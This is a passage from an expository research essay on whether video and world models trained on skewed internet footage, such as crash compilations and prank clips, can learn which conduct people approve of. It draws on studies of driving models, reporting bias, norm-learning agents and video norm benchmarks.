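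Part of the gap between the models may have other causes. The new model had trained on other videos from the accident collection, whereas Vista and GEM had not trained on that style of footage. Its training also gave extra weight to the parts of the picture that contained other road users. When the filming car leaves its intended path, the cause may partly be weak control over the car's motion rather than a learned expectation of safe endings. The 8% rate of false collisions is also imprecise, since it represents 4 clips out of 50. But a rise from around 10% to 86% is too large for these factors to explain entirely, and *ReSim* supports the same diagnosis. Yang and colleagues added 88,000 clips from a driving simulator, some with random steering and speeds, to about 4 million clips of real driving. People who compared videos from the different models judged that the new one followed dangerous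 commands better than earlier models did.

Viral clips are skewed the opposite way. Collisions have a low selection weight in routine driving datasets and a high one in crash compilations, so a model trained only on compilations would presumably predict too many crashes. The direction of the skew doesn't depend on whether the footage comes from the internet. *Vista* (Gao, Yang et al., 2024) describes a model trained mainly on about 1,735 hours of YouTube driving video, left after the researchers removed 15 hours of irrelevant content by hand. This footage was evidently much more like the long, quiet drives in CROWD than the clips on the Telegram crash channel.

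Robot datasets tend to leave out failures as well. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted a world model to their robot's surroundings using only successful demonstrations of moving a cup. They then gave it 71 sequences of movements that had failed on the real robot. An automatic measure rated 65 of the predicted videos as closer to success than to failure. This measure somewhat overstates how often the model wrongly predicts success. In a separate set of 15 failures, it counted 13 predictions as successes, while human raters counted 8.

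Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a model can fit its data and still miss failures. If the data show only one action in each situation, then for every predictor that uses both the situation and the action, another that uses only the situation has exactly the same log loss on that data. Training therefore need not teach the model what a different action would have led to, though the model may still predict this by generalizing from related situations. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a robot world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations still produced realistic failures, such as an arm that stopped short of its target.

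### Where the preference for safety came from

Predicting a crash is useful only if something then steers the car away from it. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests the use of predictions to choose a path on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores driving plans. The team picked 200 scenes in which two driving systems proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. A world model predicted a video for each path, and a formula rated the videos and chose one.

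Vista's predictions helped only a little in choosing the better path. Paths chosen with them scored 0.637 on average, compared with 0.783 for paths chosen with the mixed-data model's predictions. Choosing at random would have scored between 0.48 and 0.58, and always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959.

The team also drove a research van toward a pedestrian dummy that someone pulled across the road on a cart. They tested the system on 60 camera images from six trials, half from before the dummy began to cross and half from afterward. For each image, the system chose whether to drive on or brake, and the human driver's choice counted as correct. Before the crossing, the system chose correctly every time with Vista and 90% of the time with the mixed-data model, whose three errors were all cases of braking slightly early. Once the dummy was crossing, the system braked every time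 with the mixed-data model but only 30% of the time with Vista.

Both world models used the same formula, and people had written it:

R = S · (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

The safety factor S is 1 if nobody comes within half a meter of the car in the predicted video. Otherwise it is at most 0.5, and it is lower the sooner someone comes that close. T measures how long the car keeps at least a meter of clearance. P rewards progress on a clear road and slowing down when driving on would cause a conflict, while C rewards smooth driving. For one image with the dummy in the road, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 with the mixed-data model's predictions. With Vista's predictions, driving on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, so the system drove on.

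The preference for safety came entirely from this formula. The accident videos taught the world model what a collision looks like and when one is coming, but not that drivers should avoid it. A fraudster staging a crash for insurance money could reverse the formula and use the same predictions to find one. Vista did badly with the formula because the formula can't penalize collisions that never appear in the predicted video.

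Gao and colleagues had earlier tried to base the reward on Vista's uncertainty instead of a hand-written formula. The model makes several predictions for the same image and action, starting from different random noise, and the reward is higher when the predictions agree. In 1,500 cases from a dataset that Vista had not trained on, the average reward fell as the proposed path moved further from the one the human driver had taken.

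This method uses frequency as a substitute for approval. An action scores well if its results are easy to predict, which tends to mean the action is common in the footage. This works tolerably when most of the filmed drivers drive well. If most of them tailgated, tailgating would presumably score well too. An unusual but correct maneuver, such as driving onto the sidewalk to let an ambulance pass, might score badly.

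The mixed-data model is not ready to drive a car. It takes about 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame video on one graphics processor, and it cannot predict conflicts that develop outside the view of its single front camera.

### Whether more data removes the skew

More clips from the same sources would not correct the skew in the shop example. Sixty million clips instead of sixty would let a model estimate the 17% very precisely, but the figure would still be 17%. A larger model could use subtler cues, such as a friend standing at the end of the aisle with a phone, to separate more pranks from ordinary visits. That would improve its predictions of what happens in clips, but people would be no more likely to upload ordinary visits.

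Text has a similar skew because people rarely mention what is obvious, a tendency known as reporting bias. English text, for example, contains "people murder" more often than "people breathe". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that image captions have the same gap. Somebody who posts a photo of a cat and a dog has no reason to write that the cat is on the left or that there are no parrots. The team estimated that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of roughly two billion captioned images, give the position of one thing relative to another, and that a similar share mention what is absent.

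They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The versions differed in size and amount of training data. Larger versions were no better at judging positions or telling whether a photo showed the moment before or after an event. They improved very slightly at understanding "not". They also got better at counting, which comes up more often in captions, but at that rate they would need several orders of magnitude more computing power to match people. Adding translated captions from other languages made one version worse on three of the four tests.

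Asking people for the missing information worked much better. When the team paid people to caption 100 photos under ordinary instructions, 2 captions mentioned what was absent. When the team asked for that information, 52 did. The team could not afford to build a full training set this way, but it fine-tuned an existing model on data in which 39% of the examples involved counting. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data.

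The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence. The scaling tests covered only one family of models, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the trends might not hold at much larger scales. Some newer models in their comparison nearly solved the test of positions. One of these, Qwen2-VL, scored 98.3% with only 7 billion parameters. That fits the view that the choice of data matters, but its developers have not published enough about its training to settle the question. None of the models came close to human performance on the word "not".

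When people write captions or film conduct, they leave out what they consider too ordinary to record, and collecting more captions or videos does not change this habit. But a caption contains only the words its writer chose, whereas a camera also records whatever is in the background, such as the other shoppers in a prank video. OpenCLIP also failed to learn certain skills, while the worry about video is that a model will learn the wrong frequencies. The caption study is therefore a reason to doubt that scale will correct the skew in video, but it does not measure that skew.

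Robot world models are a closer comparison, because what their training data lacks is conduct and its results. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changed successful robot movements so that they should fail, for instance by loosening the grip, and checked whether 12 model configurations predicted the failure. DreamDojo, a world model trained on a large amount of human video, predicted it in 48.7% of cases with 2 billion parameters but in only 12.8% with 14 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller version on robot demonstrations, most of them presumably successful, raised its completion rate on normal tasks from 14% to 92% but lowered the share of failures it predicted to 23.1%. The failure percentages match fractions of 39, so the test was probably small. Several general video generators did better, scoring up to 87.2%, but they received the failure as a written description, which may be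 easier to follow than a list of motor commands.

The kind of data a developer adds seems to matter more than the amount. In a simulated set of tasks, Xu and colleagues started with a model that rated about 80% of failing movements as likely successes. When they trained it more often on the failures already in its data, the figure was still 78%. The team then took successful demonstrations, altered the movements partway through, ran them to see which failed, and trained the model on the results. The figure dropped to an average of 38% across four training runs, although in the main run the model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful movements, up from 31%. For the shops, the equivalent would be footage of the same aisles and kinds of customers on days when nobody tipped over a basket. A larger collection of popular clips would contain very little of this footage.

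## Whether footage shows which conduct is approved

Even if a developer collected footage of the same aisles on uneventful days, and a model learned exactly how often customers tip over one another's baskets, that alone would not teach the model that shoppers and staff object. It could learn this only if their objections appeared somewhere in the footage.

### Two societies with the same footage

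There is a short argument that predictive training without explicit labels can't recover approval. It has three premises:

1. The trained model depends only on the footage, the training program and chance, such as the random numbers that set its starting parameters.
2. An attitude that leaves no trace in the footage does not change the footage.
3. Two societies could therefore produce identical footage even though one approves of some conduct and the other condemns it.

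If all three hold, the same program would produce the same model in both societies, apart from random variation, so whatever that model implied about approval would be wrong for one of them.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If A₁ and A₂ are two possible sets of attitudes and F is the footage, then

P(A₁ | F) / P(A₂ | F) = [P(F | A₁) / P(F | A₂)] × [P(A₁) / P(A₂)]

If both sets of attitudes are equally likely to produce the footage, the first ratio on the right is one, so watching it doesn't change the odds. This holds for any amount of footage and any size of model.

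Footage of a prank may not show whether the target agreed to it. For example, two clips might each show a man tipping over a woman's basket and the woman shouting at him. In the first she is a stranger, and in the second she is his sister, who agreed to the prank and rehearsed the shout. If the sister acts well enough, viewers can't tell from the clips which woman minded.

The first premise holds for a model that learns from video alone, but not for one that also learns from text, since people often write that theft is wrong. The second is true almost by definition. The third is weak because people who condemn something usually behave differently from people who like it, for example by complaining, staying away or hiring guards. If the shoppers in one society enjoyed having their baskets tipped over, they would presumably not hold on to them when a stranger with a phone came near.

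If the footage captured everything, one theory of norms would rule out the third premise. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines an action as normative if a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning support it, where sanctions include smiles and praise as well as criticism and punishment. By this definition, two societies that sanction the same things have the same norms. But cameras miss a lot of sanctioning. Gossip, which the theory describes as pervasive in most societies, mostly happens later and elsewhere. The definition also leaves out disapproval that nobody expresses. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a practice but believe that the others accept it. Footage of such a group might look just like footage of people who were happy with the practice.

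Visible reactions also need interpretation. If drivers in some country honked to applaud, a clip of a car running a red light amid honking would look the same there as anywhere else. Longer footage would reveal the difference, because drivers who received applause would not wave in apology, and others would start to copy them. But to interpret that footage, an observer has to assume that people tend to avoid what others punish, a modest assumption that the training loss doesn't contain.

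The argument therefore holds for attitudes that leave no trace, but most attitudes leave some. How much a model could learn about approval depends on how many of these traces survive filming, uploading and editing, and how reliable they are.

### What reactions can and cannot show

A reaction cue is an event in the footage that may show approval or disapproval. Titles and comments can provide similar evidence if they stay attached to the video. Any of these cues can also be misleading or unrelated to whether people approve of the conduct.

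| Trace | What it often indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Honk | Another driver objects | Drivers also honk at someone who has properly stopped for a pedestrian |
| Flinch | Someone expects to get hurt | People flinch on fairground rides they paid for |
| Apology | The person admits a fault | Many people say sorry when somebody else bumps into them |
| Concealment | The person expects disapproval | People also hide birthday presents and PINs |
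| Pursuit | Someone wants to stop the person | A shop assistant may be returning a forgotten wallet |
| Repair | The person feels responsible for the damage | Staff mop up spills whoever caused them |
| Police stop | An officer suspects an offense | Police also stop drivers for routine checks |
| Laughter | Somebody is enjoying it | The victim may not be |
| Title or comment | The writer's opinion | Uploaders write titles to attract clicks, and commenters can be sarcastic |

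Several cues together make an innocent explanation less likely. A man who slips a bottle into his coat, looks around for staff and runs when a guard shouts is probably stealing it.

The most common response to minor misconduct may be no visible response, which would be easy to mistake for approval. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, used 450 written scenarios to ask 871 people how observers would react to everyday norm violations. Doing nothing made up 22% of the expected reactions when the observer was a relative or close friend of the violator, and 60% when the observer was a stranger. Verbal or physical confrontation fell from 35% for relatives and close friends to 8% for strangers.

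Participants expected strangers to be the most hostile observers and to hide their hostility most often. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 65% of the emotions they expected from strangers, compared with 47% of those they expected from close friends and relatives. These are expectations about written stories, and real behavior may differ. Still, the people around a supermarket prank or a driving offense are mostly strangers to the person responsible, so their silence is poor evidence of approval.

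The six language models in the same study predicted more sanctions than people did. A video model with that bias would be especially likely to mistake unpunished conduct for acceptable conduct, because it would overestimate how often people punish violations.

Disapproval can be subtle even in writing. *SCENE* (2026), which studies norms in group chats, counts it as a sanction when two members respond with an eye-roll emoji or when nobody responds and the conversation continues as before. Its examples of disapproving emoji include the skull, which many people post under funny videos to mean they are dying of laughter.

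Strong disapproval can also remove the evidence of what people disapprove of. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that online communities often enforce their rules by removing or ignoring a post instead of explaining what was wrong with it. If moderators take down a cruel video before a developer collects it, neither the cruelty nor the objection to it reaches the model.

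Curators remove more of the signs of whether conduct was approved. For example, the CROWD dashcam collection excludes confrontations and police stops. A program that trims clips to the main event may also cut the apology that follows, and a model trained only on frames gets no audio, such as honking.

### How much a honk is worth

A small calculation shows how reactions and silence differ as evidence. Suppose a dashcam films a maneuver that is equally likely to be a violation or a compliant act in the eyes of other drivers on that road. A honk follows 20% of violations and 2% of compliant acts. These rates are invented. If someone honks,

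P(violation | honk) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.91

If nobody does,

P(violation | silence) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.45

A honk raises the probability that an act was a violation from 50% to 91%, while silence lowers it only to 45%. Drivers don't honk at most violations, so silence is nearly as likely after a violation as after a compliant act.

Silence across many clips is stronger evidence than silence in one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that other drivers consider a maneuver a violation, and that they honk after 20% of violations and 2% of compliant acts. If ten clips show the maneuver and nobody honks in any of them, the probability that it is considered a violation falls to 12%. This calculation assumes that the clips are independent and that any honks would have been audible. If editors put music over three-quarters of all honks, a honk can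 be heard after only 5% of violations and 0.5% of compliant acts, and ten clips without an audible honk lower the probability only to about 39%.

| Soundtrack | After a honk | After one silent clip | After ten silent clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honks audible | 91% | 45% | 12% |
| A quarter of honks audible | 91% | 49% | 39% |
| No sound | – | 50% | 50% |

If music hides most of the honks in driving clips, a honk that can still be heard is as informative as it would be without the music, but the absence of honking is almost no evidence that a maneuver was acceptable. An observer who didn't know the music was hiding honks would still treat ten clips without honking as good evidence that the maneuver was fine.

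Selection can also make honks less informative. If 20 of 100 violations and 2 of 100 compliant acts draw honks, about 91% of honks follow violations. Suppose people are ten times as likely to post the undeserved honks, because viewers enjoy watching someone rage at a driver who did nothing wrong. The posted clips would then contain as many undeserved honks as deserved ones, and a honk would indicate a violation only 50% of the time. If people were more likely to post all honks, regardless of fault, the figure would stay at 91%. As with rainy journeys, selection does no harm when it depends only on something the model can observe.

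If a model receives sound, predictive training lowers its loss when it learns to anticipate honks. It could learn that a honk follows one kind of maneuver 20% of the time and another kind 2% of the time, but these are still only frequencies of honking. The calculation above links honks to disapproval because it starts with acts already sorted into violations and compliant acts, unlike the footage, and assumes how often each kind draws a honk.

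### Whose approval a prank clip records

A man tips over a shopper's basket while his friend films and laughs. The shopper looks upset, and an employee comes over to complain. Half a million people later watch the clip, and some comment that the man should be ashamed of himself. These people react differently to the same act, so a model cannot recover a single judgment of approval from their reactions.

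In a prank clip, the friend's laughter is prominent on the soundtrack because the friend is closest to the microphone. A model that learned to predict laughter after someone tips a customer's basket would be accurate for prank clips. If a developer then treated laughter as a sign of approval, a robot might learn that customers like having their baskets tipped.

The victims shown on a prank channel aren't a fair sample of people who get pranked. A prankster who asks for permission before posting will end up mostly with people who laughed when they learned about the camera. Another may find that furious victims attract more viewers and post those instead. In both cases, the share of angry victims depends more on which clips the prankster posts than on how people feel about being pranked.

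Staged clips do contain some information about approval, however. An actor playing an outraged shopper needs the audience to believe the outrage, so the script reflects what its writers think people resent. But a staged clip can just as easily show a victim who is delighted by something most people would hate. Viewers may not know that the performer consented, and the people a robot meets in a shop have not consented to anything.

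View counts are even weaker evidence of approval, because disgusted and admiring viewers each add one view. People who enjoy a clip of a stunt may still not want anyone to try it on their own street. A clip can therefore get many views because of conduct that the bystanders in it condemn.

Approval also depends on who is acting and where. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, people often direct sanctions at roles in a context rather than at particular individuals, and practices differ between cultures. For example, an employee can empty an abandoned basket without anyone objecting. A model might learn such differences if the role and the place are visible, just as it can learn that pranks are common in some genres of video. If it can't tell the contexts apart, its predictions will mix the reactions of several communities and may match none.

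People can also disapprove of how others react. Participants in the study by Rai and colleagues expected observers to gossip about violations but did not think observers should. Similarly, a viewer may side with the shopper until she throws a tin of beans at the prankster. Even if a model predicted everyone's reactions perfectly, the developer would still have to decide whose reactions should guide a robot.

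### Unintended action in fail videos

People judge an action partly by whether it was deliberate. A shopper who knocks over a basket by accident can usually apologize and help pick things up, while someone who does it as a prank may have to leave the shop. Researchers have used fail videos to test whether models can learn to tell accidents from deliberate actions.

For *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) cut YouTube fail compilations into 20,338 clips, totaling more than 50 hours. They chose fails because people in ordinary action datasets are usually competent and make few mistakes. Workers marked the moment when the action starts to go wrong in all 6,739 test clips and in 7,368 of the training clips. Their marks typically agreed to within about half a second.

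The team then trained networks on unlabeled clips using three tasks whose answers could be taken from the video itself. In the first, a program changed the playback speed and the network estimated the frame rate. In the second, the network predicted a summary of a missing moment from the moments before and after it. In the third, it put three shuffled snippets back in order. The full detector still needed labels. The team used the labeled clips to fit a simple classifier to each network's output, and the classifier sorted one-second snippets into intentional action, unintentional action and the transition between them.

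| Method | Found the moment of failure within one second |
|---|---|
| People | 88.0% |
| Network pretrained on a large set of labeled action videos and fine-tuned | 75.9% |
| Estimating playback speed | 65.3% |
| Always guessing the typical moment, near the middle | 53.1% |
| Filling in a missing moment | 52.0% |
| Reordering snippets | 43.3% |
| Chance | 25.9% |

The speed puzzle was the most useful, perhaps because accidents tend to be sudden. Epstein and colleagues note that a person who sits down slowly appears to do it on purpose, unlike one who drops into a seat. Filling in a missing moment is the puzzle most like predictive training, and it did slightly worse than guessing the same point in every clip. These networks were small by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence about what a model trained on a million hours of video could do.

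Current video generators also have some trouble with fails. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, assembled 1,487 segments, most of them from the Oops! collection and the rest from recordings of cooking mistakes. They stopped each segment at the point where the accident became unavoidable and had generators continue it. Without guidance, the continuations tended to return to routine action, much as the driving models avoided crashes. They came closer to the real accident when a separate AI model watched the same opening and supplied a written description of what was about to go wrong. The frames evidently contained some of the necessary evidence, but the generators used it better as text.

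*Learning Goals from Failure* (Epstein and Vondrick, 2020), a follow-up to Oops!, tried to infer what people had been attempting. The researchers trained a model on the marked moments of failure and also trained it to detect when they had swapped parts of a video or spliced in another one. The model sorted snippets into the three categories with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for the fine-tuned network from the earlier study.

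They also used it to "auto-correct" failures. A program adjusted the numbers that represent a failed action inside the model until the model classified the action as intentional, while keeping the sequence coherent. The team then searched for real clips with similar numbers, and these often showed somebody succeeding at what the first person had failed to do. A decoder that turned the numbers into words was also somewhat more likely to name the goal, and less likely to name the mishap, after the correction.

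None of this measures approval. Most shoplifters intend to steal, and most people who slip on ice have done nothing wrong. A detector of unintended action would flag a thief who drops a bottle but not one who gets away with it. Auto-correcting a botched prank would presumably produce a successful prank. *Tragedy Plus Time* (Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang, 2022) later added finer labels to 2,100 of the clips, with 44 categories for what people were trying to do and 30 for what happened instead. These labels would help a model understand an event such as a fall from a bicycle, but they don't record whether anyone objected to what the person was doing.

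### Separating what is present from what people mention

If behavior and reactions reflect approval without showing it directly, a model might be able to estimate approval as a hidden variable. Researchers have used a similar approach to correct for reporting bias in photo captions. For instance, people rarely describe bananas as yellow because bananas are usually yellow. A classifier trained on captions alone learns to predict when people mention yellow, so it may miss most of the yellow bananas.

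Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, split this prediction into two parts. Let I be the image, let z be 1 if a concept is present in it and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if people mention it. Then

h(y | I) = r(y | z = 1, I) · v(z = 1 | I) + r(y | z = 0, I) · v(z = 0 | I)

Here v estimates whether the concept is present, r estimates whether people would mention it if it is present or absent, and h is the resulting prediction of whether the caption mentions it. For a photo of bananas, v might give a 95% chance that yellow is present, and r might give a 10% chance that people mention it when it is. The model then predicts a mention with a probability of about 9.5%, which fits the caption even though v remains high.

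Training compares only h with the captions, so the model never receives the true value of z. The equation alone does not separate v from r, either. If v were 1 for every image, r could fit the captions by itself and the loss would be the same. To prevent this, the team first fixed r at values that mean people mention a concept exactly when it is present, which forced v to learn something useful about the images. After two of the four passes through the data, the team let r adjust.

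The method worked fairly well when tested on 73 kinds of object for which a separate dataset recorded what was in each image. Average precision, a standard score for such classifiers, rose from 63.7 for an ordinary caption-trained model to 66.8 for v. A model trained on the true object labels reached 76.3, so the split closed about a quarter of the gap between training on captions and training on true labels. On a set of Flickr photos, the score for predicting users' tags roughly doubled, from 5.7 to 11.2. Giving an ordinary model as many parameters as the split one did not improve it, so the gain came from the split.

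The nearest equivalent for video would separate what people do from what they film. Replacing "present" with "happened" and "mentioned" with "uploaded" gives the selection formula again. This separation would help correct frequencies, but it would be harder than with photos, because an unfilmed shopping trip isn't in the dataset, while a bicycle that nobody mentions is still in the picture.

To separate what people do from what they approve of, the model would need z to represent whether a stated group approves of the conduct in a clip, and y to represent a visible reaction such as a honk. One part of the model would then estimate approval, and the other would estimate how readily people show it. In principle, this could explain why strangers stay silent about things they dislike.

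The photo method's starting assumption does not carry over well to conduct. Assuming that people mention exactly what is in a photo is a reasonable approximation, because they seldom mention things that are absent. The corresponding assumption for conduct is that people react whenever they disapprove and stay silent whenever they approve. But the survey by Rai and colleagues suggests that, among strangers, people who disapprove usually stay silent. With this starting assumption, the hidden variable might end up representing whether a scene is loud, funny, or full of people who know one another, since all of these help to predict reactions.

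Misra and colleagues could also check their result against a record of what was in the pictures. A developer checking an estimate of approval would have to ask people what they think of the conduct, and their answers would be explicit labels. A small number of these labels might be enough to help the method separate approval from frequency, which would be much cheaper than labeling everything. But the method would no longer be learning approval from footage alone.

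### Agents that learn rules by watching others

Two 2026 studies tested whether language-model agents can work out a community's rules from behavior and reactions. The studies are only indirect evidence about video models, because the agents learned during a task rather than through predictive training. However, the researchers knew the true rules, so they could check whether the agents had found them.

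*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed an agent as a newcomer in a simple grid world, such as a café or a clothing store, with 5 to 9 other characters. A hidden rule applied to everyone, such as one forbidding a certain door or requiring a queue to zigzag. The 50 rules were arbitrary so that agents could not rely on what they already knew about manners. Characters could physically break a rule, but any who did received a red X that everybody could see. The agent had 200 steps to pursue its own errand and write down what it believed the rule to be. The researchers then froze that belief and tested the agent in new situations.

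Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, finished its errand without breaking the rule in 55.3% of the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the team told it the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. People reached 88.0%, counting only the best performance observed for each rule.

The agents' beliefs improved most after they had broken the rule themselves, less after another character broke it, and hardly at all after compliant behavior. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to stay six squares away from characters in other groups. It watched others break this imaginary rule 173 times without penalty, and kept the belief until it received an X for a move of its own. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

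A model that learns from internet video can only watch other people obey rules, break them and face the consequences. It never breaks a rule and gets told off itself. The agents used this kind of evidence badly. Training might overcome this weakness with enough examples, since a model that predicts millions of clips adjusts to all of them, including the uneventful ones. Li and colleagues gave a small model additional training, which raised its success on unfamiliar rules from zero to 13.7% at best, but it still learned almost nothing from other characters' behavior.

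Wynn and colleagues tested whether agents can tell a rule from a habit. A newcomer agent joined two others to discuss exam questions. The group had a hidden rule, such as including a lightning symbol in every message, and answered "No response." whenever the newcomer broke it. The other agents also had unenforced personal habits, such as using a star or the invented word "velmish". A second model, called a normative module, analyzed earlier conversations and edited the newcomer's messages to fit the rule.

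Modules that followed the rule better also copied more of the habits. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. One module correctly identified the lightning symbol as a requirement but also listed the star, "velmish" and the word "side". Modules designed to pay attention to the group's refusals copied the habits somewhat less.

The team then made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The modules mostly kept copying, and both their rule-following and the newcomer's accuracy on the exam questions dropped steeply. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both fell by more than half.

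The modules treated what the group did as what the group required, which is close to the mistake that worries people about video. NormGym's result is more encouraging. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an additional habit that carried no penalty. The model still followed six of the eight rules perfectly, and it never mistook the habit for the rule.

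The studies used different models and different sanctions. In one, a red X appears immediately on the character that broke the rule. In the other, "No response." shows that something was wrong with a message but not which part of it. Street footage is usually closer to the second case. A driver may change lanes without signaling, brake late and stop across a crosswalk within a few seconds, and a honk that follows could be about any of these or about another car.

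## Recognizing disapproved conduct and avoiding it

A model might learn from street footage which maneuvers other drivers honk at and still make those maneuvers itself. People often confuse three abilities. A model represents disapproval if its internal numbers differ reliably between conduct that a stated group objects to and conduct that the group accepts. It reports disapproval if it answers correctly when asked whether the group would object. It avoids disapproved conduct if it does something else when it acts.

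Researchers test what a model represents by freezing it and fitting a probe, a small classifier that tries to read this information from the model's internal numbers. They test what the model can report by asking it questions. They have to let it act and count what it does to find out what it avoids.

### Why accurate prediction does not prevent violations

Suppose that in a supermarket's continuous recordings, 20% of the customers who pass the grapes eat one without paying, and that the staff disapprove. People who eat a grape tend to glance around first, and an employee who notices may come over. A model that predicts this behavior accurately may well represent the difference between eating a grape and squeezing an avocado, because only eating the grape goes with glances and visits from staff. If a developer connected the model to a language model, the combined system might also report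 the difference.

But if a policy picks its actions at random in proportion to the model's predictions, a simulated customer it controls will eat a grape on 20% of its visits. The customer will also glance around first, because the grape eaters in the footage do.

In symbols, D(c | x) is again the share of conduct c in the data in context x. Let z(c, x) be 1 if the staff disapprove of that conduct and 0 if they don't. The policy commits a violation with probability

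V(x) = Σ_c z(c, x) · D(c | x)

which is the frequency of violations in the data. The values of z determine which actions count as violations, but they don't change the probability of any action. For disapproval to affect behavior, the policy needs an extra term, such as

π(c | x) ∝ D(c | x) · exp(−λ · z(c, x))

Here λ sets how strongly the policy avoids what the staff dislike. With λ = 3, grape eating falls from 20% to about 1%. Predictive training does not push λ away from zero, because the loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the data. Lowering the predicted rate of grape eating from 20% to 5% would raise the average log loss by 0.14.

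A policy can also avoid violations without representing disapproval. If it always picks the most probable action, it will never eat a grape in this shop, because 80% of customers don't.

### EgoNormia and the most appropriate action

Two benchmarks test whether models that take in both video and text can report what people consider appropriate. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 videos from Ego4D, a large collection of footage from wearable cameras. The team sampled each distinct pairing of a scenario and a verb to get a wide range of situations, so the mix doesn't reflect how often those situations occur in life or in Ego4D.

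In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. A model receives the clip and five options for what the person wearing the camera should do next. It picks the most appropriate action, then the best reason for it, and then every sensible action. In the mud scene, keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping, and the right answer is to get to dry ground first.

An AI model wrote the options, altering details of the scene to produce plausible wrong ones. The researchers then removed questions that language models could answer without seeing the video. Two people checked each remaining question, and the researchers settled disagreements. They rejected 58.3% of the material they started with.

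The scores below are percentages. In the middle column, a question counts as correct only if both the action and the reason were right. The last column shows how much the actions marked as sensible overlap with the correct set.

| Who answered, and from what | Best action and reason | Sensible actions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, video | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o, video | 39.8 | 59.6 |
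| GPT-4o, written description of the scene | 21.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 17.7 | 55.9 |
| o3-mini, written description of the scene | 41.5 | 65.0 |
| Best result from always picking the same option | 25.3 | 40.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best on the main measure. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do much better. The team read the models' written reasoning for 100 of the questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. Models did relatively well on safety and worst in shopping scenes.

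EgoNormia doesn't show whether models find violations harder to recognize than proper conduct. Most of the wrong options are things a reasonable person might do, so choosing one shows poor judgment about priorities more than a failure to recognize a violation. The question about sensible actions tests this more directly, but GPT-4o scored 59.6 on it with the video and 55.9 without any information about the scene, so most of its score came from a general idea of which actions are sensible anywhere.

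Picking an action from a list is still a kind of report about which action is appropriate. The model is told to choose the most appropriate action, so the test can't show what it would do if someone gave it a task without mentioning appropriate behavior.

### VideoNorms and violations in television shows

In *VIDEONORMS*, Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask about norm violations directly. They took 15-second clips from eight television shows, four American and four Chinese, including *Friends*, *Suits* and the Chinese sitcom *Home with Kids*. Half the shows are set in workplaces. The team included comedies partly because their characters often break norms for comic effect.

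Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro processed each clip and generated a norm that applied to it, a label of "adherence" or "violation", and evidence from the words and gestures. Three annotators who had grown up in the relevant culture then corrected its output. They changed 18% to 26% of the entries for each American show and 42% to 53% for each Chinese one. The final benchmark contains the 542 items on which the annotators agreed or two further reviewers produced a clear majority.

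A model receives the clip, a transcript and a statement of the norm, and decides whether the behavior follows or breaks the norm. Varimalla and colleagues score the answers with macro F1, the average of one score for violations and another for adherence. Each score falls when the model misses cases or wrongly flags others. Of the seven openly available models they tested, InternVL3.5 did best on the American clips with 71.5, and LLaVA-OneVision did best on the Chinese ones with 64.9. There is no human score for comparison, but the annotators' disagreements suggest that people would also make mistakes. Before filtering, all three annotators agreed on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones.

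The main results don't show whether violations were harder than adherence, because the statistical analysis compares the two cultures. For adherence, the odds of a correct answer were 57% higher on American clips than on Chinese ones. The analysis found no such difference for violations, possibly because there were fewer of them.

LLaVA-NeXT-Video's scores suggest a bias toward calling conduct acceptable. Adherence makes up 63.7% of the American items and 82.9% of the Chinese ones, so a program that always answered "adherence" would score 38.9 and 45.3. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 39.0 and 45.3, so it apparently gave that answer for nearly every clip. A model that treated everything people do on screen as acceptable would also behave this way.

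Varimalla and colleagues also tested a version of InternVL3.5 with parts of the input missing.

| Input | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Video only | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Video and transcript | 71.5 | 56.4 |
| "Adherence" every time | 38.9 | 45.3 |

On the American clips, the dialogue alone was nearly as useful as the dialogue and pictures together. This was not true of the Chinese clips, and the team speculates that poor transcripts or a greater reliance on gesture in Chinese conversation might be the reason. Increasing the model from 8 billion to 14 billion parameters did not improve its score for either culture.

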